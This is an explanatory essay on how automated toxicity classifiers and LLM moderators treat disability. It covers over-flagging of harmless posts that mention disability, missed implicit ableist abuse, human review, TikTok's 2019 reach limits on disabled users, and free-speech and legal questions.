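Researchers sometimes have to infer human involvement in moderation from how quickly posts are labeled. Bluesky, a smaller social network, says it combines AI and human moderators. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) estimated the role of each by measuring how long after publication posts received a moderation label. This is only a rough guide, because a system can apply a label automatically after a user reports an old post.

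Even a small error rate means many mistakes at this scale. TikTok reported that its automated systems had a precision of 97.6%, which is the share of items they acted on that broke its rules. If that rate held for all the decisions it marked as fully automated, about 3.7 million of them would have been wrong in six months. These errors would include videos as well as text, and nobody outside TikTok knows how many involved disability. The EU requires platforms to report accuracy separately for each of its official languages, but not for posts about different groups of people.

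Some sites use the score only to decide which posts moderators read first. Hutchinson and colleagues asked whether these sites start with the high scores or the low ones, because the order determines who has to wait.

Suppose a site holds every comment until a moderator approves it, and 1,000 comments are waiting. Moderators review 100 an hour, starting with the lowest scores because those comments are easy to approve. A comment in 300th place waits three hours. If mentioning a disability raises its score and moves it to 700th place, it waits seven hours, and other readers may have lost interest by then. If the moderators start with the highest scores instead, the same bias gets the comment approved sooner. On a site that publishes comments first and checks the highest scores later, the bias causes no delay, but it sends more comments about disability to moderators, who may remove some by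 mistake.

A queue has no threshold, so a shifted score matters only if it changes a comment's position relative to the others. If hundreds of comments have almost the same score, a rise of 0.01 could move one of them past most of the others. Human review does cause delays. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the EU data, found that platforms with more automation enforced their rules faster, while manual moderation often took longer.

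If a comment scored above a threshold, Coral's software warned the writer that it might be toxic and let them change it. If the revised comment scored below the threshold, the software published it. Otherwise it held the comment for a moderator, who could see the score. The Discourse plugin can also ask writers whether they are sure they want to post.

When a site warns writers that a draft comment scores too high, a writer can avoid the warning by leaving out the disability. On a site with a threshold of 0.5, "I am a person with mental illness" would trigger a warning at 0.62. If the writer deleted the last three words, the score would fall to 0.08 and the comment would appear. The warning may offend the writer, and readers would no longer learn that the writer has a mental illness. The site would record a published comment and no removal, so statistics about removals and appeals would miss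 this effect. To detect it, the site would have to keep first drafts and check whether writers delete mentions of disability more often than other descriptions of themselves.

**Sentiment monitoring.** Hutchinson and colleagues noted in 2019 that a biased sentiment model could distort measurements of public attitudes to topics related to disability. The average score difference matters directly here because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comments, while a bias moves the scores in the same direction.

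A bus company might compare the scores of comments that mention wheelchair users with the scores of all its other comments. In the pronoun test, mobility phrases lowered scores by an average of 0.11. If that drop held for the company's data, comments mentioning wheelchair users would score about that much lower even if everyone liked the buses equally. The company might then spend money on a problem that doesn't exist. It might also get used to low scores for those comments and overlook a real decline in the service.

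Toxicity scores have already distorted research results in a similar way. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) compared Perspective's classifications of online comments with human labels. Perspective agreed with the humans on 92% of the comments, but it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The correlation was weak, at 0.12, but it was enough to change the results when the researchers studied how toxicity related to identity disclosure and the number of likes. They didn't test disability, but the statistical problem would be the same. An analyst can reduce it by labelling a sample by hand to estimate the classifier's errors.

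**Ranking people.** Employers often have a fixed number of interviews to offer, so the score an applicant needs depends on the other applicants. If 200 people apply for ten interviews and the tenth and eleventh are 0.01 apart, the tenth would lose their interview if the classifier lowered their score by 0.02 for mentioning a disability. The same penalty wouldn't change the outcome for someone far above or below the cutoff.

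The next employer an applicant tries may also use the same model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026), 90% of US employers use AI tools to sort and rank job seekers, and most of them rely on the same few suppliers. An applicant whose CV gets a lower score from a widely used tool could therefore lose many opportunities without learning why, whereas a forum user who loses a post can write another or go elsewhere. Researchers have used pairs of CVs to test whether hiring models penalise a mention of disability.

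### How much human review can repair

A gap in flag rates can cause harmless comments to be hidden, as an invented example shows. Suppose people write 10,000 harmless comments that mention disability. A classifier flags 5% of them, but would flag only 2% without the mentions, so it flags 500 comments instead of 200. The site hides each flagged comment until a moderator reads it, and the moderators restore 80%. Of the 300 extra comments flagged, 240 reappear after a delay and 60 stay hidden.

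Human review has reduced the gap in permanent removals from 3 percentage points to 0.6, but it hasn't reduced the relative difference. Two and a half times as many harmless comments still stay hidden, 100 instead of 40. To lower that ratio, the moderators would have to correct errors about disability more reliably than other errors.

The result also depends on what prompts the review. Suppose moderators look at a hidden comment only if its writer appeals, and one writer in ten does. They would then review 30 of the 300 extra comments and restore 24. The other 276 would stay hidden, more than four times as many as before, even though the moderators are just as accurate.

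The share of decisions that people complain about may be lower than one in ten. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counted 45.3 million internal complaints that very large platforms decided in the second half of 2025. Even if every complaint had concerned one of the 630 million decisions that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the same period, the share would be about 7%. The true share is probably lower, because Google Search alone received 17.8 million complaints and is not one of the eight social media platforms in their data.

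When people do complain, they often win. The platforms in Maynard's count reversed 39% of those decisions at least in part. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the law took effect, or about 50 million. People are more likely to appeal bad decisions than good ones, so these percentages aren't error rates for all of the platforms' decisions. None of the figures shows how often the complaint involved disability.

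Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content, including some where the platform had left abuse online. Often it couldn't see the content. For example, it asked Google for more than 850 items and received two. Its decisions aren't binding, and it doesn't know how often platforms carry them out.

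According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*, published on November 30, 2026, Meta has four months to give European users of Facebook and Instagram more accessible ways to challenge its decisions. This could help more users get wrongly hidden posts restored, but it won't help people who shortened a comment after a warning or never learned that a score had affected them.

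### Which mistakes reach a human

Platforms can also choose which posts to review without waiting for a complaint. A common approach is to automate the decisions where the model's confidence is high and send the rest to a person. Hu tested this with LLM moderators by removing the least confident half of the decisions and measuring the error rate in the other half. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17% to 8%. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

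Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers can work especially badly for harmless posts. Llama-3.1-8B was usually confident even when it wrongly flagged a harmless post, and its confidence and accuracy on harmless items differed by about 73 percentage points on average. Many of its false alarms would therefore never reach a reviewer. If a model is equally confident in its mistakes about disability, this approach will leave those mistakes in place. Sending half of all posts to humans would also be far too expensive for a large platform.

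*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) relied on much less human work. An LLM labelled conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, as toxic or non-toxic. A second model then picked out 1,874 conversations, about 1.5% of the total, that the LLM might have got wrong. Two of the researchers read these and corrected 169 labels, 155 from non-toxic to toxic and 14 the other way. In this sample, the LLM missed abuse much more often than it over-flagged. But the researchers could correct only what the second model had selected, so if neither model treats a raised score for "autistic" as a possible error, no reviewer will see the comment.

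Even a careful reviewer can't see a flag-rate gap by reading comments one at a time. The gap is a difference between two groups of comments, one of which consists largely of comments that nobody flagged, so finding it requires counting the flags in both. A moderator who restores a harmless comment about deafness corrects one error, but can't tell from it that the classifier makes this error more often than others.

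### Whether reviewers overrule the score

Reviewers may also trust the classifier too much. A moderator using Coral's software saw the toxicity score next to the comment, and a high score could make an ordinary sentence look suspicious. The closest experiments involved other groups or other kinds of decisions, so they can only suggest how moderators might judge comments about disability.

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people judged tweets with and without explanations written by GPT-3, an early LLM. The explanations led some of them to misjudge tweets, including by calling harmless ones hateful.

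The strongest evidence that people defer to biased AI comes from hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured a particular race. According to a summary in *BiasLab* (2026), participants picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI advice picked candidates from the different groups at equal rates. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, told the university's press office that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious, HR Dive reported. A disability bias would rarely be obvious to a moderator who sees only individual comments.

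Professionals don't always defer this much. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice in 55% of cases and were no more likely to reject it when the AI was discriminatory. EU Policy Lab (2024), describing the same project, reports that when people ignored the advice, they tended to follow their own prejudices, such as treating some nationalities as more reliable. A moderator who finds talk of psychosis disturbing might likewise uphold a wrong flag or remove a comment that the classifier had scored correctly.

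*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people checking legal cases against a list of requirements followed some of an AI's incorrect recommendations but caught most of them. Overall, the correct recommendations helped more than the incorrect ones hurt. Errors are easier to catch in that task than in judging toxicity, because a reviewer can look for a specific item in a file.

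Some comments about disability are easy to judge too. Almost any moderator would restore "I am a deaf person", whatever its score. Deference to the score probably matters more for comments that might make a reasonable person hesitate, such as a joke in which a disabled writer calls himself a "crip", or a frank description of a suicidal episode. The 80% restoration rate in the invented example is therefore probably too low for plain self-descriptions and too high for some of the things that disabled people most need to discuss.

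The way a tool presents its advice can help. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested different kinds of AI assistance for people reporting illegal content. It found that an "evaluative" design made people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but also slowed them down when the AI was right. A moderator with hundreds of posts to read may not have the extra time.

### When live text differs from training text

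The gap in a site's own comments may not match the gap in a published test. Hutchinson and colleagues warned that all the problems they described could get worse if a model is applied to text that differs from what its developers used, because models generally perform less well on unfamiliar text.

New vocabulary is one cause. The training data of a classifier trained before 2020 didn't include the phrase "long Covid", so its developers couldn't have known how it would score text by people who describe themselves that way. LLMs are trained on more text but have the same problem. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that an LLM's decisions reflect past language and not the way a particular community uses words now. This matters for disabled people's forums, where members may use a diagnosis or an old insult in ways that outsiders don't.

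A change of topic can have the same effect even if every word is familiar. In Jigsaw's training comments, mental illness often came up alongside guns, homelessness and drugs. On a support forum, it comes up alongside medication, sleep and bad days at work, and members may swear when discussing them. If many of these comments already score just below the threshold, the small increase from mentioning a disability will push more of them over it than on a polite forum. The flag-rate gap could therefore be very different on the two forums, even with the same classifier and threshold.

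The model can also change. Hartmann and colleagues describe unnumbered updates to Perspective, and after one of these, a site that kept its threshold at 0.8 could start flagging different comments. Sites that used Perspective now face a larger change, because it is closing and Jigsaw will not help them move to another service. A score of 0.8 from a different model may correspond to a much milder or much harsher comment, so these sites will have to choose their thresholds again.

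Regular testing can detect such changes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system in which an LLM labels samples of a platform's content to estimate how much of it breaks the rules. The team compares the LLM's labels with human labels before using it, then repeats the comparison on new samples to detect changes in the policy, the content or the model.

An overall test of this kind could still miss a problem with comments that mention disability. Suppose these make up 1% of a site's harmless comments, and an update raises their false-alarm rate from 2% to 5%. The rate for the whole site would rise from 2% to only 2.03%, which nobody would notice. To find the problem, the site would have to separately test comments that mention disability, and collect enough of them to get a reliable rate.

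## Does over-flagging restrict disabled people's free expression?

Over-flagging probably restricts what some disabled people can say online, but the evidence doesn't show how many people it affects or how many posts they lose. The argument is that disabled people write about disability more often than others do, so a classifier that penalizes the subject mostly penalizes them. Platforms may then remove their posts or show them to fewer people, and some writers may change their words or stop posting. People who read or search for posts about disability would then find fewer.

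The first step is an assumption. Researchers have tested the second step on moderation services, but evidence about working platforms comes mostly from users' accounts and one set of leaked documents. Evidence for the last two steps comes almost entirely from interviews.

### Who writes about disability?

Hutchinson and colleagues are very likely right to assume that disabled people mention disability more often than other people do, but that alone doesn't make disabled people the main group affected. According to the United Nations, about 16% of the world's population is disabled. If disabled people mentioned disability five times as often as everyone else, they would write slightly less than half of the mentions, and parents, teachers, nurses, journalists and others would write the rest.

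The burden on each person would still be unequal. In this example, the average disabled writer would run into the classifier's bias five times as often as the average writer without a disability. A blind woman who posts every day about her guide dog would run into it far more often, while a disabled person who never mentions disability wouldn't run into it at all. The free-speech argument therefore applies mainly to people who write about their disabilities, for instance to campaign or to find others like them.

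### Do platforms restrict more posts about disability?

A post with a high score can reach fewer readers even if it stays up. According to *Lost in Moderation*, platforms also limit who can see posts by age or country, attach warnings to posts, or stop recommending them.

Proebsting and colleagues tested moderation services on texts that human labels or age ratings marked as harmless, including plot summaries of films and television shows, so any flag was a false alarm. They then estimated the effect of each subject, such as disability or religion, on flagging, while holding constant the other subjects, the length of the text and the presence of slurs.

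When a text was about disability, the odds of a false alarm rose by about 6% with Anthropic's Claude as the moderator, but fell by about 16% with Llama Guard and 14% with OpenAI's service. Scores rose with Perspective and Google's service, and fell with OpenAI's. Google's result is hard to interpret because its service also scores whether a text is about health. A post about living with epilepsy may correctly receive a high health score, which would affect the post only if a site chose to block health topics.

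The results also depended on the kind of text. On very short phrases built from templates, Perspective's median score for harmless phrases about disability was almost three times its median for all harmless phrases. OpenAI's service flagged almost none of the disability phrases, perhaps because OpenAI had used similar templates in training. Posts about disability could therefore fare worse than other posts, about the same, or better, depending on which service a platform chooses.

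Neither of these audits counted removals on a working platform. To do that, researchers could publish pairs of similar posts from many accounts, with a disability mention in only one of each pair, and compare how many the platform removed and how many people saw the rest. They would need many pairs because views vary greatly even between similar posts. The European Union's database of moderation decisions can't replace this experiment because it lists the platforms' reasons but not the posts themselves, so researchers can't pick out the ones about disability. A platform could measure removals and views much more easily by sampling its own records.

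### What blind TikTok users report

The most detailed accounts of moderation come from blind people on TikTok. For *I Got Flagged for Supposed Bullying*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 60 visually impaired users by phone or video call over about a year. To find them, the researchers searched TikTok for words such as "blind", then followed users and left friendly comments to win their trust. They had planned to ask about entertainment, friendships and accessibility, but added questions about moderation after several people brought it up.

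The paper is about the 20 of the 60 interviewees who described being moderated. They were between 19 and 62 years old, 14 were women, and 15 were legally blind, meaning their sight was severely impaired but not necessarily gone. One in three is not a reliable rate of moderation, because the researchers added their questions about it partway through. They also interviewed no sighted users for comparison.

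The paper's title comes from a woman whose video TikTok flagged for bullying. She told the researchers she had been answering someone who harassed her about her disability. She appealed, but TikTok upheld its decision. TikTok also removed another user's reply to a joke video in which a woman said she never makes blind friends. A third user complained that TikTok took down blind users' videos but did nothing about trolls' rude comments.

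Lyu and colleagues suggest that the replies contained harsh words, which software can easily detect, while the trolls insulted people without using any. One troll, for example, asked a blind woman how she knew she was clean after using the toilet. *Lost in Moderation* documents this kind of mistake by text classifiers. In a hand-checked sample of false alarms, between 6% and 9% of each service's errors were replies challenging hateful speech. The sample covered many groups, not only disabled people.

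The interviews can't establish that a classifier made the same mistake on TikTok. The paper doesn't reproduce the removed videos, and the researchers inferred the harsh language in the joke about blind friends from its removal. Some replies may have broken the rules. One woman said she tells trolls off "in a very, not nice way". If a reply was abusive, TikTok was not wrong to flag it, although it was unfair to punish only the person who had been provoked.

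One account does point clearly to automatic text filtering. A woman quoted her father in a video about his abuse of her in childhood. TikTok rejected the video for hate speech in a split second, before anyone could have reported it. She then posted the same video without captions, in effect a small perturbation test, and it stayed up. Her father's hateful words in the captions probably triggered the filter, rather than any mention of disability.

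Other cases had nothing to do with text. One user couldn't see how the camera was framing the shot, so their face was often at the top of the screen. TikTok apparently mistook the user for a naked child because their strapless dress was just out of view. An accessible warning about the framing might have prevented this, but a fairer toxicity score would not have.

Lyu, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a more direct report of the bias that Hutchinson and colleagues measured. For *I'm Constantly Getting Comments Like, 'Oh, You're Blind'*, they spoke to 41 blind TikTok users who were women or LGBTQ+. One avoids certain words in videos because TikTok sometimes flags "blind" as bullying or harassment. The researchers describe this as keyword filtering that ignores context. They may be right, but a viewer's complaint could also have led to the flag.

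The 2024 and 2026 papers come from the same project, and the troll's question about the toilet appears in both, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm the earlier one. The interviews for the 2026 paper took place in 2022 and 2023, so they don't show how TikTok treats the word "blind" now.

### TikTok's limits on disabled users in 2019

The evidence that TikTok once deliberately hid disabled people's videos is much firmer. In 2019, the German news site Netzpolitik obtained the company's moderation rules and interviewed a source inside TikTok, whose identity and employment contract it had checked. Its report, *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, describes a rule about people TikTok considered highly vulnerable to cyberbullying.

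The rule required moderators to mark videos of disabled people as "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country where they were uploaded. For a user in Germany, this cut the possible audience from about a billion people to 5.5 million. TikTok also automatically tagged videos by users it considered especially vulnerable as "Auto R" once they had between 6,000 and 10,000 views. Beyond a certain number of views, this tag kept a video out of the For You feed, the recommendations people see when they open the app.

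The rules gave facial disfigurement, autism and Down's syndrome as examples. Moderators had about half a minute on average to decide whether someone in a video had such a condition. TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos it limited automatically. Some had used the hashtag #disability or described themselves as autistic in their profiles. Others were fat, or had a rainbow flag in their profiles.

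TikTok told Netzpolitik that it had meant well, had never intended the approach as a long-term solution, and had since replaced the rules. The documents show that the rules were in force until at least September 2019. The Guardian's *TikTok admits censoring certain users' videos to stop bullying* (2019) treated the company's response as an admission.

The company wrote a rule about disabled people, and moderators decided whom to limit under it by looking at faces and bodies. Software enforced the limits, but no text classifier made those decisions, so the case isn't evidence that biased toxicity scores reduce anyone's audience.

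The case does show that a platform can take away most of a person's potential audience without telling them or deleting anything, so a count of deleted posts would miss these limits. One woman on the list, a 21-year-old who posted dance videos, learned about the limits from the journalists. She was on the list because of her weight, not a disability, but the limits worked the same way.

The case also shows how an attempt to protect people can silence them. Techdirt's *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2019) linked the policy to public demands that platforms stop bullying. Constantin Grosch of AbilityWatch, a German disability organisation, told Netzpolitik that such measures should restrict the bullying rather than its victims. A toxicity classifier could cause a similar problem even without a rule about disabled people. If mentioning autism raised a post's toxicity score, and a platform stopped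 recommending posts with high scores, autistic people who wrote about autism would reach fewer people.

### Shadowbans and "algorithmic ableism"

A platform shadowbans a user when it shows their posts to fewer people without telling the user. People therefore usually infer a shadowban from a fall in views or comments, which makes shadowbans very hard to study from the outside.

In *Bestie vibes only*, Jess Rauchberg, a researcher and disabled content creator, describes running an Instagram account called @disabledphd. Shortly after publishing an infographic about models of disability in October 2020, Rauchberg noticed that the account no longer had any engagement, and later learned that many other disabled creators believed the same had happened to them.

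The timing makes a shadowban plausible but doesn't prove that the infographic caused one. Instagram could have changed its recommendations for everyone, reacted to an earlier post, or had a technical fault. Other disabled creators' similar experiences make coincidence less likely. But people who suspect a shadowban are more likely to share their experiences than people whose audience grew.

The TikTok interviews include the same kind of inference. One blind woman noticed that her dance videos got far fewer views than videos that used only her voice. She concluded that TikTok "doesn't want to show people because I'm blind". Her suspicion was reasonable because TikTok had limited disabled people's videos before, but her viewers may have preferred to hear her talk. Another woman said her followers stopped getting notifications of her live streams, so she had to invite them one at a time with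 a screen reader. Missing notifications are better evidence of suppression than low view counts because they don't depend on viewers' tastes, though a technical fault could also have caused them.

Other users can also get an account restricted by reporting it. In The Markup's *Every Day That I Don’t Get My TikTok Account Back* (2024), Violet, a creator with dwarfism, described losing an account and guessed that people had reported it as a child's. A friend with dwarfism had criticised a popular creator's ableist joke, then lost an account because many of the creator's fans reported the friend. If these explanations are right, the platform's mistake was to trust hostile users, and removing bias from its text classifier wouldn't have helped.

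In *TikTok's Digital Eugenics* (2020), Rauchberg argued that shadowbanning and algorithmic moderation erase disabled users' content. Rauchberg's *Shadowbanned*, a book chapter about disabled, queer and trans creators on TikTok, argues that social networks often build existing forms of oppression into their algorithms and that the resulting censorship is not accidental. TikTok's 2019 rules support that claim for the company at that time, because it wrote them deliberately. They don't show that TikTok intends every later restriction, and a classifier can learn a bias from comments without anyone intending it.

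In November 2026, *Sickfluencers, the Covid-Conscious Lesbian Bar and the Algorithmic Ableism Trap*, a KQED podcast episode featuring Rauchberg, used the term "algorithmic ableism" for the way platforms suppress disabled creators while amplifying ridicule of them. Many disabled people recognise this pattern, in which a person can lose an audience for her own videos while a video mocking her spreads widely.

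Biased classifiers, written rules, false reports from users, and recommendation systems that favour whatever provokes a reaction can all restrict disabled people's expression. The harm may feel the same in each case, but the solutions differ. Retraining a toxicity model would not stop a recommendation system from promoting mockery that draws many viewers.

### Coded words and silence

Whatever caused the restrictions, some disabled people changed how they write and speak. One blind woman wanted to warn her followers that bullying can lead to suicide. She had heard from others that TikTok punished the word "kill", so she talked about people who "unlife" themselves. This practice, known as algospeak, includes altered spellings as well as substitute words. People without disabilities use it too, but Proebsting and colleagues found self-harm flags on texts about disability, which suggests that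 disabled people may need it more often.

Changing a word is often a small burden, and the woman still got her warning out. But "unlife" can sound flippant in a serious discussion, and someone who searches for "suicide" might not find her video. Avoiding "blind" is a greater burden because it is the ordinary word for the speaker's disability. A blind person who can't use it has to choose a vaguer term or leave listeners to work out the disability.

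Other people said less. One woman told Lyu and colleagues that she tries to keep her videos "as neutral as possible" and no longer answers rude comments, because offending the wrong person could lead to a report and a ban. Another had thought of a harsh reply, but a friend with more experience of TikTok persuaded her not to post it. These women feared trolls and false reports at least as much as software, so better classifiers alone might not have led them to say more.

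In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), researchers asked disabled creators about hypothetical AI tools that would hide ableist comments. Some feared that the tools would take words out of context and remove harmless comments about disability or reclaimed words such as "cripple". One said this could "inadvertently chill or silence" conversations about disability and bodies. These fears were predictions, based partly on the creators' bad experiences with existing moderation.

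People can censor themselves because of a false belief. If a blind man avoids the word "blind" because he wrongly thinks TikTok will flag it, his audience still doesn't hear the word. His avoidance isn't evidence that the classifier is biased, and retraining the classifier wouldn't end it unless he heard about the change and believed the company. Secrecy about moderation adds to the problem because people have to guess which words are safe.

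Interviews probably miss people who have stopped posting altogether. Both TikTok studies looked for users who openly described themselves as blind, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people who didn't use such words. Anyone who had deleted their account, or removed every mention of blindness to avoid trouble, was probably not interviewed. The studies can show that self-censorship happens, but they may understate how far some people take it.

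### What readers miss

When people write less about disability, readers lose out too. The disabled woman who removed the captions from the video about her father could keep it online only by doing so. A friend with a hearing impairment could then no longer follow videos of this kind, so the woman had to explain in messages what happened in them.

In the TikTok interviews, people also described how finding such posts had helped them. One blind interviewee had been afraid to have children because the children might get lost in public. Videos by blind mothers, with advice such as dressing children in bright colours, made parenthood seem possible. Another interviewee belonged to a group of visually impaired mothers who met after one of them posted a TikTok video inviting others to join a support group. The group takes a trip together every year.

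A biased classifier could prevent a meeting like that without anyone noticing. The woman who posted the invitation might see that few people had answered, but the mothers who never saw it wouldn't know they had missed anything. Researchers could estimate this loss by comparing what people find on two versions of a platform, one of which corrects the bias against disability mentions. The interviews can't provide that comparison because they include only people who found the videos.

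### Can a private company restrict free speech?

Even if all four steps are true, some people would deny that this is a free-speech problem. Constitutional guarantees such as the US First Amendment restrict governments, and TikTok is a company. Platforms also have speech interests. A forum for bereaved parents may ban jokes, and a newspaper may choose which readers' comments to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them.

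Nobody is owed an audience. Most videos reach few people, whoever makes them, and a recommendation system has to put some posts ahead of others. If a disabled comedian's sketches get few views because people don't find them funny, the platform hasn't wronged him.

These are good objections to a demand that platforms guarantee disabled people a certain number of readers, but they are much weaker against a demand for equal treatment. A deaf woman can accept that nobody has to read her post and still object that the platform would have left it up if she hadn't written "deaf". She is comparing how the platform treats the post with and without that word, which is also what a perturbation test measures.

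An accidental error also doesn't express the platform's views. A company that bans bullying is taking a position on bullying, but if its classifier removes "I am a deaf person" as abuse, the company is failing to apply its own rule. Correcting the error wouldn't force it to publish anything it wanted to reject. The argument that moderation is the platform's own speech fits TikTok's 2019 rules better, because the company had chosen whose videos to show less. Those rules were also more openly discriminatory than an accidental error, so a legal right to choose doesn't settle whether the choice was fair.

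A platform's size also affects how much over-flagging restricts expression. Someone whose posts disappear from a small forum can usually find another one. A platform with a billion users is harder to replace, especially for people with a rare condition who are looking for one another. A restriction there can keep someone out of public debate even though no government has banned them from speaking. This gives the public a stronger reason to care how the company applies its rules, though it doesn't make the company a state.

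Human rights law mainly binds states, but it also requires them to regulate some private conduct. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in 2011 that states must protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, as far as that right can apply between private parties. The disability convention also requires states to act against private discrimination, whether or not it is intended. In the European Union, Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their terms.

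These rules don't give anyone the right to publish on a particular platform, but they support requiring large platforms to check whether their moderation wrongly restricts disabled people more often than others, and to correct it if it does. However, if a government punished platforms only for wrongly removing posts, they could avoid penalties by leaving up more of everything, including the abuse that drives some disabled people offline.

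## What harm follows when classifiers miss ableist abuse?

When platforms leave ableist abuse online, some disabled people post less, hide their disability, or do much of the moderation themselves. Classifiers contribute to this because they often give low toxicity scores to insults that contain no rude words. In a 2025 comparison, three commercial toxicity classifiers rated ableist comments roughly half as toxic as disabled people did. Nobody knows how much abuse stays up because of a classifier, since platforms' rules and human moderators also let some of it through.

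A classifier that relies mainly on individual words can both miss abuse and flag harmless posts. It may give a harmless post a higher abuse score because it contains "autistic", yet give a low score to a cruel remark in polite language.

### Both errors in the same model

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found this combination in four small LLMs from Google, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each model whether 2,121 sentences were ableist towards autistic people, and included the text around each sentence.

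The models often labelled a sentence ableist because it contained "aspie" or "autie", even when autistic people were using the words for themselves. They also labelled as ableist almost every sentence containing an explicit slur, including some where the writer quoted the slur to object to it. But they often missed sentences that called autism a "deficit" or an "illness", which the human annotators had marked as ableist. Giving the models 58 examples of such sentences with the human labels didn't change this.

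The researchers concluded that the models matched keywords, while people considered who was speaking and why. They based this partly on the models' explanations, which the study limited to under five words. Explanations that short are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, but the pattern of errors also supports the conclusion.

People may disagree about whether some of the missed sentences are ableist. Clinicians use "deficit" in diagnosing autism, and someone who accepts the medical model may see nothing wrong with the word. A platform that followed these annotators would therefore flag some ordinary medical language.

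### How disabled people and AI systems rated the same comments

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025) compared AI systems with disabled people. The researchers collected 200 comments, mainly by searching Twitter and Reddit for posts that called out ableism, and classed 175 as ableist and 25 as not. Then 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people each rated up to ten comments for toxicity and ableism, on scales from 1 to 10.

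Four LLMs rated all 200 comments on the same scales, and the researchers averaged their answers over 20 runs. The researchers also ran the comments through three toxicity classifiers, which have no score for ableism, and used the highest score each one returned. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Toxicity, other comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
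|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 3.39 | 1.34 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation service | 4.03 | 2.21 | – | – |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 1.92 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 2.97 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 2.53 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 3.06 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 2.44 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
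| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 7.15 | 2.23 |

The paper's text also gives an overall average of 2.46 for the three classifiers on ableist comments. That is lower than each classifier's average in the paper's table, so the figure must be wrong if the table is correct.

Disabled people rated the ableist comments about one point more toxic than non-disabled people did. But non-disabled people's average was two points above the highest classifier average, so the gap between human and classifier ratings doesn't depend on disabled raters being unusually sensitive.

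The size of the gap is harder to interpret because people rated how offensive each comment was, which Perspective's scores don't measure. Comparing how people and the classifiers ranked the comments avoids this problem. On a measure where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Perspective's agreement with disabled people was 0.36, Azure's was 0.56 and OpenAI's was 0.57. The classifiers' rankings of which comments were worse therefore also differed from disabled people's, Perspective's most of all.

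Missing context explains part of the disagreement. The classifiers received only the comment, while the people and the LLMs also had the context that a disabled person was reading it. For example, "Are you sure you're not just doing this for attention?" accuses someone of faking if it answers a post about chronic pain, but it could be a friendly joke under a video of someone dyeing their hair green.

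The sample is small, and disabled people had already objected to many of the comments in it. Classifiers gave low scores to this kind of comment, but the sample can't show what share of all ableist abuse they miss. The LLMs date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Ableism without rude words

Phutane and colleagues classed 113 of the 175 ableist comments as implicit, meaning the writer showed bias without obvious hostility, for instance through pity or an intrusive question. The other 62 were explicit, such as slurs and threats. The LLMs' toxicity ratings for the explicit comments didn't differ significantly from disabled people's. Gemini, Claude and GPT-4 rated the implicit comments less toxic than disabled people did, and Gemini's gap was the largest.

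One implicit comment was "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart." Disabled people gave it an average toxicity rating of 9.67, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The writer may have meant to be kind, but was telling an autistic person how to feel about their own life and repeating a stereotype that many autistic people don't fit. Each comment had only six or seven disabled raters on average, so the exact average could easily have differed with other raters.

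A low toxicity score for this comment may be correct. Many people would object if a platform deleted it, and some disabled people would rather answer it. One disabled participant said a question isn't offensive if the person asking really wants to understand. But a platform that measures only toxicity can't offer a warning or a filter to people who find such comments exhausting, because the classifier doesn't detect them.

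The LLMs could often recognise ableism without rating it as toxic. Claude gave the ableist comments an average of 8.23 for ableism but 6.50 for toxicity, while disabled people gave almost the same average for both. A platform that acted on ratings of 7 or more could therefore leave up a comment that it would have flagged if it had asked Claude about ableism instead of toxicity.

### Harmless comments and the over-flagging account

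All three toxicity classifiers scored the 25 comments that weren't ableist lower on average than disabled people did, although only Azure's difference was statistically significant in the paper's pairwise tests. If classifiers penalise any mention of disability, one might expect them to give these comments higher scores than disabled people did.

The two findings are still compatible. Some of the 25 comments had nothing to do with disability, such as a complaint that Reddit is toxic. Others mentioned a health condition, including one from a person who couldn't wear masks because of a heart problem. Phutane and colleagues didn't test the same comments with the condition removed, so mentioning it may have raised a comment's score but left it low. Their result is evidence that a biased score often has no effect on a harmless comment, but it isn't evidence against the bias itself.

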